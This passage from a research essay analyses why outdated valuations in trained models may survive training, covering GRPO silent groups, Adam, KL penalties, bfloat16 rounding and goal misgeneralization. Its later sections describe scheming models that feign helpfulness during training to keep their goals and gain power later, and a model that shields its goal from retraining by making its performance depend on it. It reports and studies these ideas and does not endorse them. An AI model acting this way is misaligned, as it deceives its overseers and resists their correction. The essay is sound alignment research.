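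Suppose the best value moves by v at each step. The algorithm corrects a fraction rh of the remaining error per step, so the valuation falls behind until the correction matches the movement, which happens when

lag = v/(rh)

With r = 0.01 and v = 0.0001, the lag settles at 0.01 if h = 1 and at 10 if h = 0.001. The lag of 10 takes far longer to build up than most training runs last. After 10,000 steps, the best value has moved by 1, while the valuation in the flat direction (h = 0.001) has moved by only about 0.05.

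This error is outdated in the full sense because it lies toward the model's own past values, so the model in the example checks too much and never too little. The loss does grow over time, however. Once the lag settles, the loss is v²/(2r²h), which rises as the curvature falls. In the flat direction it eventually reaches 0.05, a thousand times the settled loss in the steep direction. After 10,000 steps the loss in the flat direction is still below 0.0005, so the outdated valuation is near-rational as long as the best value hasn't moved far.

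All these figures are for plain gradient descent, and optimisers that rescale small gradients would change them considerably.

### When a model's answers all earn the same

In reinforcement learning on language models, the actions are answers to a prompt, and training pressure can also be weak because those answers earn similar rewards. If all the likely answers earn the same reward, shifting probability among them doesn't change the expected reward, and a better answer that the model almost never writes adds almost nothing to the gradient.

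Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the expected gradient for a single prompt:

size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × s^(2/3)

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers, L is the length of an answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and γ measures how strongly the network's outputs can respond to a change in its parameters. If s falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the gradient is tiny whenever the answers earn nearly the same reward, even if they are all bad.

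They then looked for such prompts in a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts on which the starting model's answers scored badly and almost identically. One of the three asked questions about passages of text, and another asked for a sentence describing a table. The model often continued the passage or table instead of doing the task.

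Reinforcement learning had less effect on prompts with a low initial spread of rewards. In the question-answering dataset, the correlation between the initial spread and the later change in reward was 0.48, compared with 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers. Across the seven datasets, reinforcement learning did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning where low-spread prompts were more common.

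To rule out the possibility that the models had just never produced a good answer by chance, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to treat several labels as correct for each example, then gave a reward of 1 for only one label and −1 for every other. For some examples, the network had not learned to give the rewarded label. On these examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients, while supervised training reached one quickly.

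They also proved that, for a simplified linear model, the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/s², whereas supervised training needs time on the order of ln(1/s). Lowering s from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies 1/s² by 100 but only doubles ln(1/s).

The classification experiment resembles an outdated valuation, because the network learned labels that were right in the first phase and kept giving them after the rewards changed. This reading is an inference, though the paper notes that the problem can arise when developers try to reverse a model's existing behaviour. The experiment is less similar to Akerlof and Yellen's case, because a network that earns −1 when it could earn 1 is losing a great deal. It fails to improve because its own answers don't give it different rewards to compare. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outdated behaviour can survive training,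 but poor evidence that it survives because it loses little reward.

On the question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10 at the default learning rate and did worse at rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher. A higher rate enlarges the updates from every prompt, so the low-spread prompts still contribute almost nothing by comparison. A preliminary round of supervised training raised the reward to 0.54. A shorter round, with 40% of the usual steps on 1% of the labelled examples, gave 96% of the benefit.

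*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models of up to 8 billion parameters and to reward models, networks trained to score answers as people would. It proved that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Training can therefore be very slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, if its scores are too close together. In some experiments, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward because the imperfect model's scores were further apart.

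This is closer to the economists' case. Suppose that answers reflecting an outdated valuation score 0.50 and answers reflecting the current one score 0.51. If nothing else distinguishes the answers, the reward variance is at most 0.000025. The scoring is accurate, but the pressure to correct the outdated valuation is weak because the loss is small.

### Groups of answers with no signal

Some algorithms cancel part of this effect by measuring each reward against the others in its group. The best known is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an "advantage":

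advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If half the answers in a group score 0.50 and half score 0.51, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns the rewards into advantages of −1 and +1. Rewards of 0 and 1 would give the same advantages, so a difference of 0.01 affects training as much as a difference of 1.

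It has this effect only if nothing else varies. If other differences between the answers give the rewards a standard deviation of 0.3, the same gap of 0.01 shifts an answer's advantage by only about 0.03. With half the answers on each side, the gap would equal its standard error at about 3,600 answers. A gap half as large would need four times as many.

Developers often train reasoning models on problems where a program marks each answer right or wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how strongly one group then moves the model. If k of the G answers are right, the update is a contrast between the right and wrong answers, multiplied by

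√(k(G − k)) / G

For eight answers, this is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when seven are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. A group that gives zero is "silent" because every answer's score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a silent group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which gives these figures:

| Chance of a right answer | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
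|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 94% |

Suppose the model in the earlier example checks its work so much that it runs out of room and fails one time in a hundred, but otherwise always succeeds. With groups of eight, 92% of groups on these problems produce no update. In most of the others, a single answer fails, and the update is about two-thirds as large as for an even split. Averaged over all groups, the pressure is about one-eighteenth of what it would be on a problem the model solves half the time, if the contrast between right and wrong answers is equally strong. This pressure is weak but not zero, and it acts on whatever distinguishes the failed answer from the others, which may or may not be the extra checking.

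Silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on a set of 215,608 maths problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. About 11% of the problems would give silent groups at any size, since the model had solved them either every time or never. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, found that during actual training on maths, only 45.8% of groups gave any signal for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 53.4% for one with 4 billion. Both of these shares were lower on logic puzzles. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that silent prompts made up between 30% and 99% of each batch. The share was highest at the start of training, when the model fails nearly everything, and near the end, when it solves nearly everything.

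The rise towards the end gives the argument its strongest form. The value placed on extra checking goes out of date because the model has become accurate, and an accurate model produces mostly groups in which every answer is correct. The improvement that makes the old valuation wrong therefore removes most of the pressure to correct it. No source makes this argument about instrumental values, but it follows from how the algorithm compares answers.

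Some versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards in a silent group contribute no gradient, so any update from that group comes from the KL penalty, if the algorithm uses one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 maths problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts, where the penalty dominated the updates. If the reference copy has the outdated valuation, the penalty helps to preserve it.

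### What newer methods do about silent groups

Researchers have mostly treated silent groups as wasted computation, since the model must write all the answers before anyone knows they are useless. The simplest remedy is to discard these groups and draw more prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced this "dynamic sampling", reports that it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a maths competition from 42 to 50. DAPO also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point.

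Later results are less favourable. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held back further improvement once accuracy had peaked and used considerably more computation. When Le and colleagues limited dynamic sampling to the same number of sampled answers as plain GRPO, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 68% on a standard set of maths problems, compared with 83% with plain GRPO.

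Other methods try to avoid the waste in advance. *Act Only When It Pays* found that prompts which teach the model nothing in one pass through the data usually teach it nothing in the next few passes either, so it skips them before the model writes any answers. Ellison and colleagues first run a short trial of the training to predict which prompts will later produce both right and wrong answers, then sample those prompts more often. In the smaller model's maths training, this raised the share of useful groups from 45.8% to 60.7% and the model's accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%.

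Discarding or skipping prompts that the model nearly always solves makes training more efficient, but it does nothing to correct an outdated habit that shows up mainly on those prompts. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* shifts training further away from them by giving more weight to prompts with low or zero success.

Le and colleagues instead train on the groups that give GRPO no signal. Their method makes every answer in an all-correct group more likely and every answer in an all-wrong group less likely. Average accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with GRPO for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points higher for an 8-billion-parameter model. *EchoRL* also trains on all-correct groups, reusing selected parts of their answers.

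Rewarding every correct answer could make a stale valuation worse, because it also rewards any unnecessary steps in the answer. Le and colleagues' method gives the largest reward at tokens where the model was most uncertain about what to write next, which they expect to encourage reflection and verification. That helps a model that checks too little, but it should strengthen the habit in one that already checks too much, though the experiments measured only how many problems the models solved.

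Groups in which every answer is wrong need a different remedy, because the model has no good answer to learn from. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains models to judge descriptions of emotion, adds the correct answer to the group so that the wrong ones can be compared with it. This resembles the supervised training that worked for Razin and colleagues, and it requires someone to know the correct answer already.

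A method is more likely to expose an outdated habit if it makes the model's answers differ. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) does this by raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, on prompts that have stopped giving a signal. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead draws more answers to each prompt, with the most going to hard prompts. Drawing more answers would also work on easy prompts, but it would take many of them. Bay and Yearick calculate that on a problem the model solves 95% of the time, a group needs 69 answers to deliver 95% of the update that an unlimited number would give, compared with 11 on a problem it solves half the time.

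## The case that training removes them in time

A firm leaves its price alone if the gain from correcting it, ½kd², is smaller than the cost of the change. Gradient descent makes no such comparison. It follows the slope of the loss, which is the curvature h times the error d, so the slope shrinks in proportion to the error rather than to its square.

The table compares gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 with a firm that pays a fixed cost of 0.001 to change its price. The curvature is 1 in both cases.

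| Error | Loss | Slope | Error the firm leaves | Error after 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.037 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0037 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00037 |

The firm corrects the largest error completely and leaves the other two alone, whereas training removes 63% of each. The economic argument therefore applies to training only if something in training acts as an adjustment threshold. Otherwise, any error with a consistent slope keeps shrinking over the thousands of steps in a run.

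This reply is weakest for flat directions, where an error can take tens of thousands of steps to halve. But developers of language models rarely use plain gradient descent, and some of their usual additions to it help correct small errors faster.

### Adam and weak gradients

The standard algorithm is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another running average v of their squares. It then changes the parameter by

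step = learning rate × m / √v

If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, m falls by a factor of 1,000 and v by a factor of a million, so Adam's step stays the same. For a parameter that is 1 away from its best value, in a direction with a curvature of 0.001, plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 needs about 69,000 steps to halve the error. Without noise, Adam at the same rate needs about 50.

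Adam also helps with valuations that seldom matter. Suppose only one batch in a hundred involves a given parameter. On average, m is then a hundredth of the gradient in those batches, but √v is a tenth of it, so Adam slows down tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for plain gradient descent. Kingma and Ba tested such a case on film reviews, each represented by which of 10,000 common words it contained. Most words are missing from any one review, so most parameters seldom matter. In this test, Adam learned faster than ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

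Noise removes much of this advantage. Kingma and Ba call m/√v the signal-to-noise ratio, and it shrinks when the gradient keeps changing sign from batch to batch. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by treating Adam as a running estimate of the gradient's mean and variance. Suppose two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 0.001, are both 0.1 from their best values, and unrelated parts of the task add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both gradients. The first parameter moves by about 10% of the learning rate per step on average and the second by 0.01%, so the steep direction is again a thousand times faster.

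Unrelated noise is probably the normal case. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of a language model's parameters receive a non-zero gradient at every step of reinforcement learning. A parameter that affects an outdated valuation therefore very likely receives gradients from other parts of the task too.

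Razin and colleagues make a similar point about prompts. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch after the contributions of all the prompts have been combined, so a prompt on which every answer earns about the same reward still adds almost nothing to the update. This happened in their experiments, which used Adam. Adam can compensate for a weak gradient when it is the only one affecting a parameter, but not when stronger gradients affect the same parameter.

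### Dividing rewards by their spread

GRPO rescales earlier, dividing by the spread of rewards within each group of answers, so it does change how much one prompt counts relative to another. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If a model has become accurate but one of its valuations is now out of date, the extra weight on questions it nearly always gets right would help correct that valuation.

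Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what GRPO maximises when answers are either right or wrong. Training maximises p, the probability of a right answer, if the division is left out, and 2 arcsin √p if it is included and groups are, ideally, very large. If the model fails with a small probability q, 2 arcsin √p is about 2√q below its maximum.

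Suppose an error of d in an outdated valuation is the only cause of failure and makes the model fail with probability d², an ordinary second-order loss. The shortfall in GRPO's objective scales with the square root of that probability, so it is 2d, which is first order. An error of 0.1 causes failures 1% of the time and an error of 0.01 causes them 0.01% of the time, but the shortfall's slope is 2 in both cases. In this ideal case, training therefore pushes just as hard on a tiny error as on a larger one. This is an inference from Davis and Recht's formula, since they don't discuss outdated valuations.

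Groups used in practice are too small for the full effect. The same formula implies that, in a group of G answers, the division multiplies the gradient of p by at most √(G − 1). That limit is about 2.6 for eight answers, whereas very large groups would give a multiplier of 10 at 99% accuracy and 32 at 99.9%. Once the multiplier stops growing, the slope again shrinks as the error does.

Developers also have reasons to switch the division off. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats the extra weight as a bias and proposes a version of GRPO without it. *Part I* (2025), which compares common reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, found that training was more stable and effective without the division when rewards hardly varied, for example on an easy set of problems. Dividing by a very small standard deviation can make the updates too large. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer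 the transformed objective to plain p, because a flexible enough model would reach the same best policy under either. They are right about the best policy, but a real training run may stop well before reaching it.

GRPO also divides by the length of each answer, which has an effect unrelated to how harmful a habit is. Each word of a right answer gets twice as strong a push if the answer is half as long, so training favours shorter right answers. This should reduce the unnecessary checking in the earlier example of a model that had become accurate. Among wrong answers, longer ones get a weaker penalty per word, so training favours length. When *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removed both divisions for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model's wrong answers became much shorter.

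### Weight decay

Training could also clear away old valuations by shrinking every weight a little at each step. In AdamW, the update is

new weight = (1 − rλ) × old weight − step

where r is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, give 0.1 as the usual λ for language models. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that the weights then amount to a moving average of past updates, in which recent updates count most. The updates that created an outdated valuation should therefore fade over roughly 1/(rλ) steps, unless later training renews them.

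In reinforcement learning, weight decay takes far too long. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which Miahi and Belilovsky describe as typical, the timescale is about 3.3 million steps. Their runs lasted 400 steps, in which decay with the usual λ would shrink an unused weight by 0.012%. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer run, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps. At the same settings, 8,000 steps would shrink the weight by 0.24%. Pre-training uses much higher learning rates, and at 0.0003 the timescale falls to about 33,000 steps.

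Decay also pushes every weight towards zero, whether or not zero is the right value. This is suited to removing machinery that the model no longer uses at all. But a model that checks its work too often still uses its checking machinery on every problem, and the gradients that preserve the useful checks can restore the weights as fast as decay shrinks them.

### Whether training ever converges

A more general argument doesn't depend on the choice of optimiser. Reinforcement learning searches for policies that earn more reward. If an outdated valuation reduces reward in training, a policy that differs only in having the corrected valuation earns more. In the example of excessive checking, answers with one check succeed slightly more often than answers with two, so training keeps making them slightly more likely until the second check is gone.

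Someone who expects old valuations to survive can accept that training would eventually remove them, but reply that real training never gets that far. This reply is hard to dismiss because the usual sign that training has finished is unreliable. Miahi and Belilovsky report that all their models converged within 400 steps, but when losses are second order, sizeable errors can remain after the reward stops rising. A reward within 0.001 of its maximum is compatible with an error of 0.03 if the curvature is 2, and with an error of 1 if the curvature is 0.002.

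Weights can also go on changing for a long time. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights after 240, 720 and 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning with its starting weights. The share that had changed kept growing.

The search argument is probably right that training pushes toward correcting an outdated valuation. Whether training finishes the correction depends on how many steps remain after the valuation goes out of date and how strongly each step pushes. A longer run would remove more of the error, so a limit on training length differs from an adjustment threshold, but any error left when training stops will persist.

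### Limits that slow correction down

Most schedules lower the learning rate during training. A high rate early on moves the model quickly away from its starting point, and a low rate later averages out noise. The usual schedule ends at 10% of the peak rate, but Bergsma and colleagues found that lowering it linearly to zero works better. With this schedule, a 610-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the usual schedule.

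A falling learning rate corrects less of the error in valuations that go out of date late in training. In a run of 10,000 steps whose rate falls in a straight line from 0.01 to zero, the last 1,000 steps remove only 39% of an error in a direction with a curvature of 1. At a constant rate of 0.01, they would remove practically all of it. Many instrumental valuations should go out of date late, if they do so because the model has become more capable. A falling learning rate still doesn't create a threshold below which errors go uncorrected, because it leaves the same fraction of a small error as of a large one.

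Clipping is even less like a menu cost, because it slows large corrections without affecting small ones. GRPO and the older algorithm PPO both use it to limit how far one round of answers can change the probability of each word. Once a word's probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%, the gradient that was raising it drops to zero until the next round. A word with a probability of 1% can therefore reach about 1.2% in one round and needs at least 22 rounds to reach 50%.

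Because of the silent groups that Bay and Yearick describe, a single batch may put no pressure on a habit that causes a small loss. But when failures are rare, the chance of a mixed group is roughly proportional to the failure rate. Pressure against the habit therefore becomes less frequent but continues as long as the habit causes some failures.

A KL penalty, which pulls the model towards a reference copy, does more lasting damage. Suppose the reference copy has the outdated valuation, at a distance D from the best value, and the penalty adds ½c times the squared distance from the reference. Training comes to rest where the two slopes cancel, at

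remaining error = D × c / (h + c)

If c is 0.01, 1% of the error remains when h is 1, and 91% remains when h is 0.001. Further training changes neither figure. But if the direction is flat only because the valuation seldom matters, the penalty also applies less often, so c falls along with h and the fraction stays the same. The formula is an inference from treating both terms as quadratic. The same fraction remains however small the original error was, so the formula describes a permanent compromise rather than an adjustment threshold.

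Developers don't always use the KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the penalty is mainly meant to keep a model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model learned to be accurate. A program that checks maths answers has no such limitation, so developers can drop the penalty and save memory. The penalty is therefore more likely to preserve outdated valuations in training on human preferences than in training on maths.

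### Updates too small to record

The way computers store numbers creates a true threshold, below which an update has no effect. To save memory, developers often use bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits per number instead of the usual 32. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. If a weight is exactly 1 and an update adds 0.001, rounding returns the weight to 1, so even a thousand such updates leave it unchanged. The gaps widen in proportion to the weight. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, calculates that rounding erases every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight.

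Under plain gradient descent each update is rhd, so a weight w stops improving once its error is below

d = w / (512rh)

With a weight of 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, an error of up to about 0.2 lasts forever. The firm's threshold is similar, but it falls with the square root of the curvature, while the rounding threshold falls with the curvature itself. Rounding can also erase weight decay, which normally changes a weight by far less than 1/512 per step. Singh found this problem in LeRobot and openpi, two widely used training libraries for robot models.

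Singh measured the consequences in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The models learned from demonstrations, either with their weights mostly in bfloat16 or with a full 32-bit copy. In the 16-bit runs, checks every 100 steps showed that rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to the 16-bit weights. These are the success rates on a set of simulated tasks with objects:

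| Model and learning rate | Mostly 16-bit | 32-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, default rate | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5, a tenth of the default | 5.1% | 80.9% |
| SmolVLA, default rate | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, a tenth of the default | 4.3% | 49.3% |

At the lower rates, even the 32-bit models had not finished learning, so those gaps might be smaller after a full run. The gap for SmolVLA at its default rate also shrank to 4.2 points when the model re-planned its movements more often. Even so, the problem was hard to detect from the training loss, which for SmolVLA at the default rate ended at about 0.29 with 16-bit weights and 0.26 with the copy.

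This way of training is common in robotics. Singh found it in a default or documented recipe in 9 of 12 open codebases. Five of those nine train only small add-on modules, at learning rates high enough for an update as large as the learning rate to survive rounding. Most updates are smaller than that, and Singh did not measure whether they survive in those five. Simple remedies include rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, and keeping the 32-bit copy. With the copy, rounding delays a correction but doesn't prevent it. In the example of the weight of 1, the copy reaches 1.004 after four updates, and the 16-bit version then jumps to the next number it can represent.

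Reinforcement learning on language models normally keeps the copy, but for a while the evidence seemed to show that training could not change most of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. They looked more closely at one training method and concluded that it never touched about 70% of the parameters. If no gradient reached those parameters, training could not correct a valuation that depended on them.

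Later measurements point to rounding instead. Miahi and Belilovsky found that nearly all parameters receive gradients, but about 99% of the changes in a single step are too small to alter the 16-bit weights, though the 32-bit copy stores them. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after whole runs and found that 36% to 92% of the 16-bit weights were unchanged, but most of this stability disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

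The delay can still take up a good part of a short run. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.1 needs about 80 full-sized steps in the same direction before its 16-bit version changes, which is a fifth of a 400-step run.

However, training may change a model's valuations even if it leaves most of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the first runs and did at least as well on every test. Reinforcement learning can therefore change a model's behavior by changing a minority of its weights. Nobody appears to have tested whether outdated valuations depend on the other weights.

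## The case that the cause is missing signal, not small loss

The arguments so far assume that an outdated valuation loses at least a little reward in training, but sometimes it loses none. Suppose a delivery robot can make a detour to pick up a spare battery. When its main battery was weak, a spare was worth a detour of up to 10 minutes. Engineers have since fitted a better main battery, so a spare is now worth only 4 minutes, but the robot still values it at 10. It therefore wrongly takes detours of between 4 and 10 minutes, and a detour of x minutes wastes x − 4 minutes.

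If training offers detours of every length from 0 to 20 minutes equally often, overvaluing the spare by d minutes wastes, on average,

loss = d²/40 minutes per delivery

This is an ordinary second-order loss. An error of 6 minutes wastes 0.9 minutes per delivery, and an error of 1 minute wastes 0.025. If every detour in training instead takes either 2 or 15 minutes, the robot makes the short trips and skips the long ones, just as it would with the right valuation. Its loss is therefore zero, and would still be zero if it valued the spare at 14 minutes. If it later works somewhere with 9-minute detours, it wastes 5 minutes on each.

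Near-rationality can't explain why this valuation survives, because it only explains why errors that cause a small loss survive. This valuation affects no choice in training, so the training loss has zero curvature with respect to it, and even training that corrected errors with the smallest losses would never correct it.

A signal of exactly zero is an idealisation, since most policies choose with some randomness. A robot that values the spare at 14 might occasionally take a 15-minute detour, and training would then push its valuation down a little. That push weakens as the valuation falls further below 15.

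### Situations that never separate the two values

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this idea formally. A training situation, such as a single maze, is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Training there never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy as well as possible. A situation is "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the intended goal.

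In their version of the keys task, mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests are approximately non-distinguishing, and mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests are mostly distinguishing. The first kind is only approximately non-distinguishing because an agent that wants keys for their own sake may gather all three before opening any chests, and so reach its reward slightly later. A real task can therefore combine a small loss with a nearly missing signal.

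Their first theorem relates the two. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training, and let ε be how far below the best possible average score training may stop, with scores running from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. That policy then scores more than βC below the best possible, where β is the share of distinguishing situations in deployment and C is the least that pursuing the proxy can reduce the score in each. Suppose α is 0.005, ε is 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8. The policy loses at most 0.005 in training, because it does perfectly in all but one situation in 200, but it loses more than 0.72 in deployment.

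When α is zero, the condition holds even if ε is zero, so even flawless training can end with the proxy. When α is above zero, the result requires some tolerance, and ε works much like an adjustment threshold. Unlike Akerlof and Yellen's firm, which is slightly wrong on every sale, this agent may be completely wrong on rare occasions. The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

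In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, Xu (2020) describes how the signal fades as cases where a proxy differs from the intended goal become rarer. If the two agree in 99% of cases, Xu estimates that improving the proxy further brings 99% less benefit. Xu's example is a model that should protect swans but has learned to protect white ones, an error that only a black swan would correct.

The obvious remedy is to look for the rare situations that would reveal the outdated valuation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse training in which an adversary picks the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For the delivery robot, the adversary would keep choosing detours of between 4 and 10 minutes. They prove that an agent trained to within ε of the best result against a perfect adversary will also score within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever mix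 of the same situations it meets there. This assumes that developers can produce the revealing situations and that the reward is correct in them.

### An agent that performs well whatever it values

Situations that would reveal an outdated value may not help correct it if the agent understands training well enough to do what its trainers want for reasons of its own. Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it does this to gain power later, and quotes an example from Ajeya Cotra (2021) that closely fits an outdated instrumental value. A model being trained to develop drugs has come to want a deeper understanding of science. It realises that pursuing this isn't always the most efficient way to develop drugs, and that people will train the desire away if they notice it. So it behaves as helpfully as it can, hoping to run huge particle-collider experiments one day. From then on, its curiosity no longer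 lowers its reward.

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that such a policy could be optimal throughout training and still perform very badly when it encounters clues that training is over.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, uses a video game to show why this problem is harder to fix. Researchers trained an agent to fetch a coin that always lay at the edge of the screen, and it learned to head for the edge instead. Moving the coin around in training corrects that mistake. But an agent that wants something else, and knows that its trainers reward coins, will fetch the coin wherever they put it, so in training it behaves exactly like an agent that wants coins.

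Which of the two emerges then depends on what Hubinger calls inductive biases, the tendency of training to find some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For example, a network that learns to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another could use colour or shape, and in practice it uses colour. Xu adds that a steady supply of revealing situations might make matters worse by teaching the agent more about what it has to imitate.

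Besides schemers, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* considers agents that want reward itself and agents with a patchwork of motives that happen to suit the training tasks. At their best, all three kinds behave identically in training, but a patchwork agent is unlikely to pursue unfamiliar strategies competently afterwards. An outdated valuation could exist in either a schemer or a patchwork agent, and it would probably do much less damage in the patchwork agent.

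### Crystallization or drift

An outdated value that doesn't lower reward in training may still change. Carlsmith uses the term "crystallization hypothesis" for the view that it won't. On this view, if an agent is already trying as hard as it can to earn reward, training can make it better at this, but changing its goals would only lower its reward. Its goals should therefore stop changing.

Carlsmith is doubtful. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever produced better stacking than expected. The altruist seems more likely to emerge with a love of well-stacked bricks and a horror of badly stacked ones than to emerge unchanged except in skill. Crystallization makes most sense if a mind keeps its goals separate from its abilities. If both depend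 on the same habits and patterns of attention, training can hardly improve the abilities without altering the goals.

Katja Grace pointed out another difficulty to Carlsmith. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples have the same reason to perform well in training. The reward doesn't stop training from turning one into the other, so the agent's goal could "float around" among all the goals that motivate good performance.

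*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* goes further, arguing that changing what a capable agent wants doesn't change its reward. The gradient on the content of its goals is therefore zero, and it ends up with goals that nobody chose, perhaps biased towards simple ones. The essay also rejects crystallization for agents that are still improving, because training may rebuild such an agent around a better design, keeping its most useful parts but storing the new agent's goals somewhere else.

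A missing signal therefore explains why training doesn't correct outdated valuations, but not why they last. If crystallization is right, the robot still values a spare battery at 10 minutes when training ends. If drift is right, it might value one at 3 or 13 minutes, or want something else.

The earlier arithmetic suggests when a weight would stay fixed and when it would drift, though this is an inference. A weight that receives no gradient stays where it is, apart from weight decay, which is tiny in reinforcement learning. But if the weight is also used for other things, their gradients keep moving it. With a learning rate of 0.01 and random gradients with a standard deviation of 1, it typically moves by about 1 in 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent and by about 2 in 40,000, since nothing pulls it back. Nearly all of a language model's parameters do receive gradients, so strict crystallization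 looks less likely than drift.

Drift could also bring the signal back. An agent that wants paperclips, but expects training to make it want staples, gains little by playing along, so Carlsmith guesses that it wouldn't. Its goal would then affect its behaviour and its reward again, and training could correct the goal. A smaller change might not stop the agent from playing along. If it expects to end up wanting only blue paperclips, it loses something to the cost of paint but still gets paperclips. Carlsmith is unsure how big the changes would be, but suspects that low slack would make them large.

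An agent might try to protect its goal from training by making its performance depend on that goal. In Xu's example, a model that wants to "eat apples" replaces a number n in its calculations with n times the length of that phrase, divided by 10. The phrase has ten characters, so the calculations stay correct. If training alters the goal, they go wrong everywhere. This would turn a flat direction in the loss into a steep one centred on the outdated value. Carlsmith thinks this would be very hard for any model that isn't wildly superhuman, because even the tiniest change of goal would have to reduce its performance.

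### Whether a misunderstood goal still costs reward

Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that models are very unlikely to reach this state if they understand the training goal before they become strongly goal-directed. A language model has read a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, so it should already have a fair idea of what it means to follow instructions and behave ethically. Early training can make that idea its goal. The idea will be wrong in places, but the model has no better one, so it can't pretend to pursue the real goal while secretly pursuing its own. When its mistakes reduce its reward, the easiest correction is to improve that idea. Building a second, more accurate idea and pursuing it only as a means to the first would be a much bigger change.

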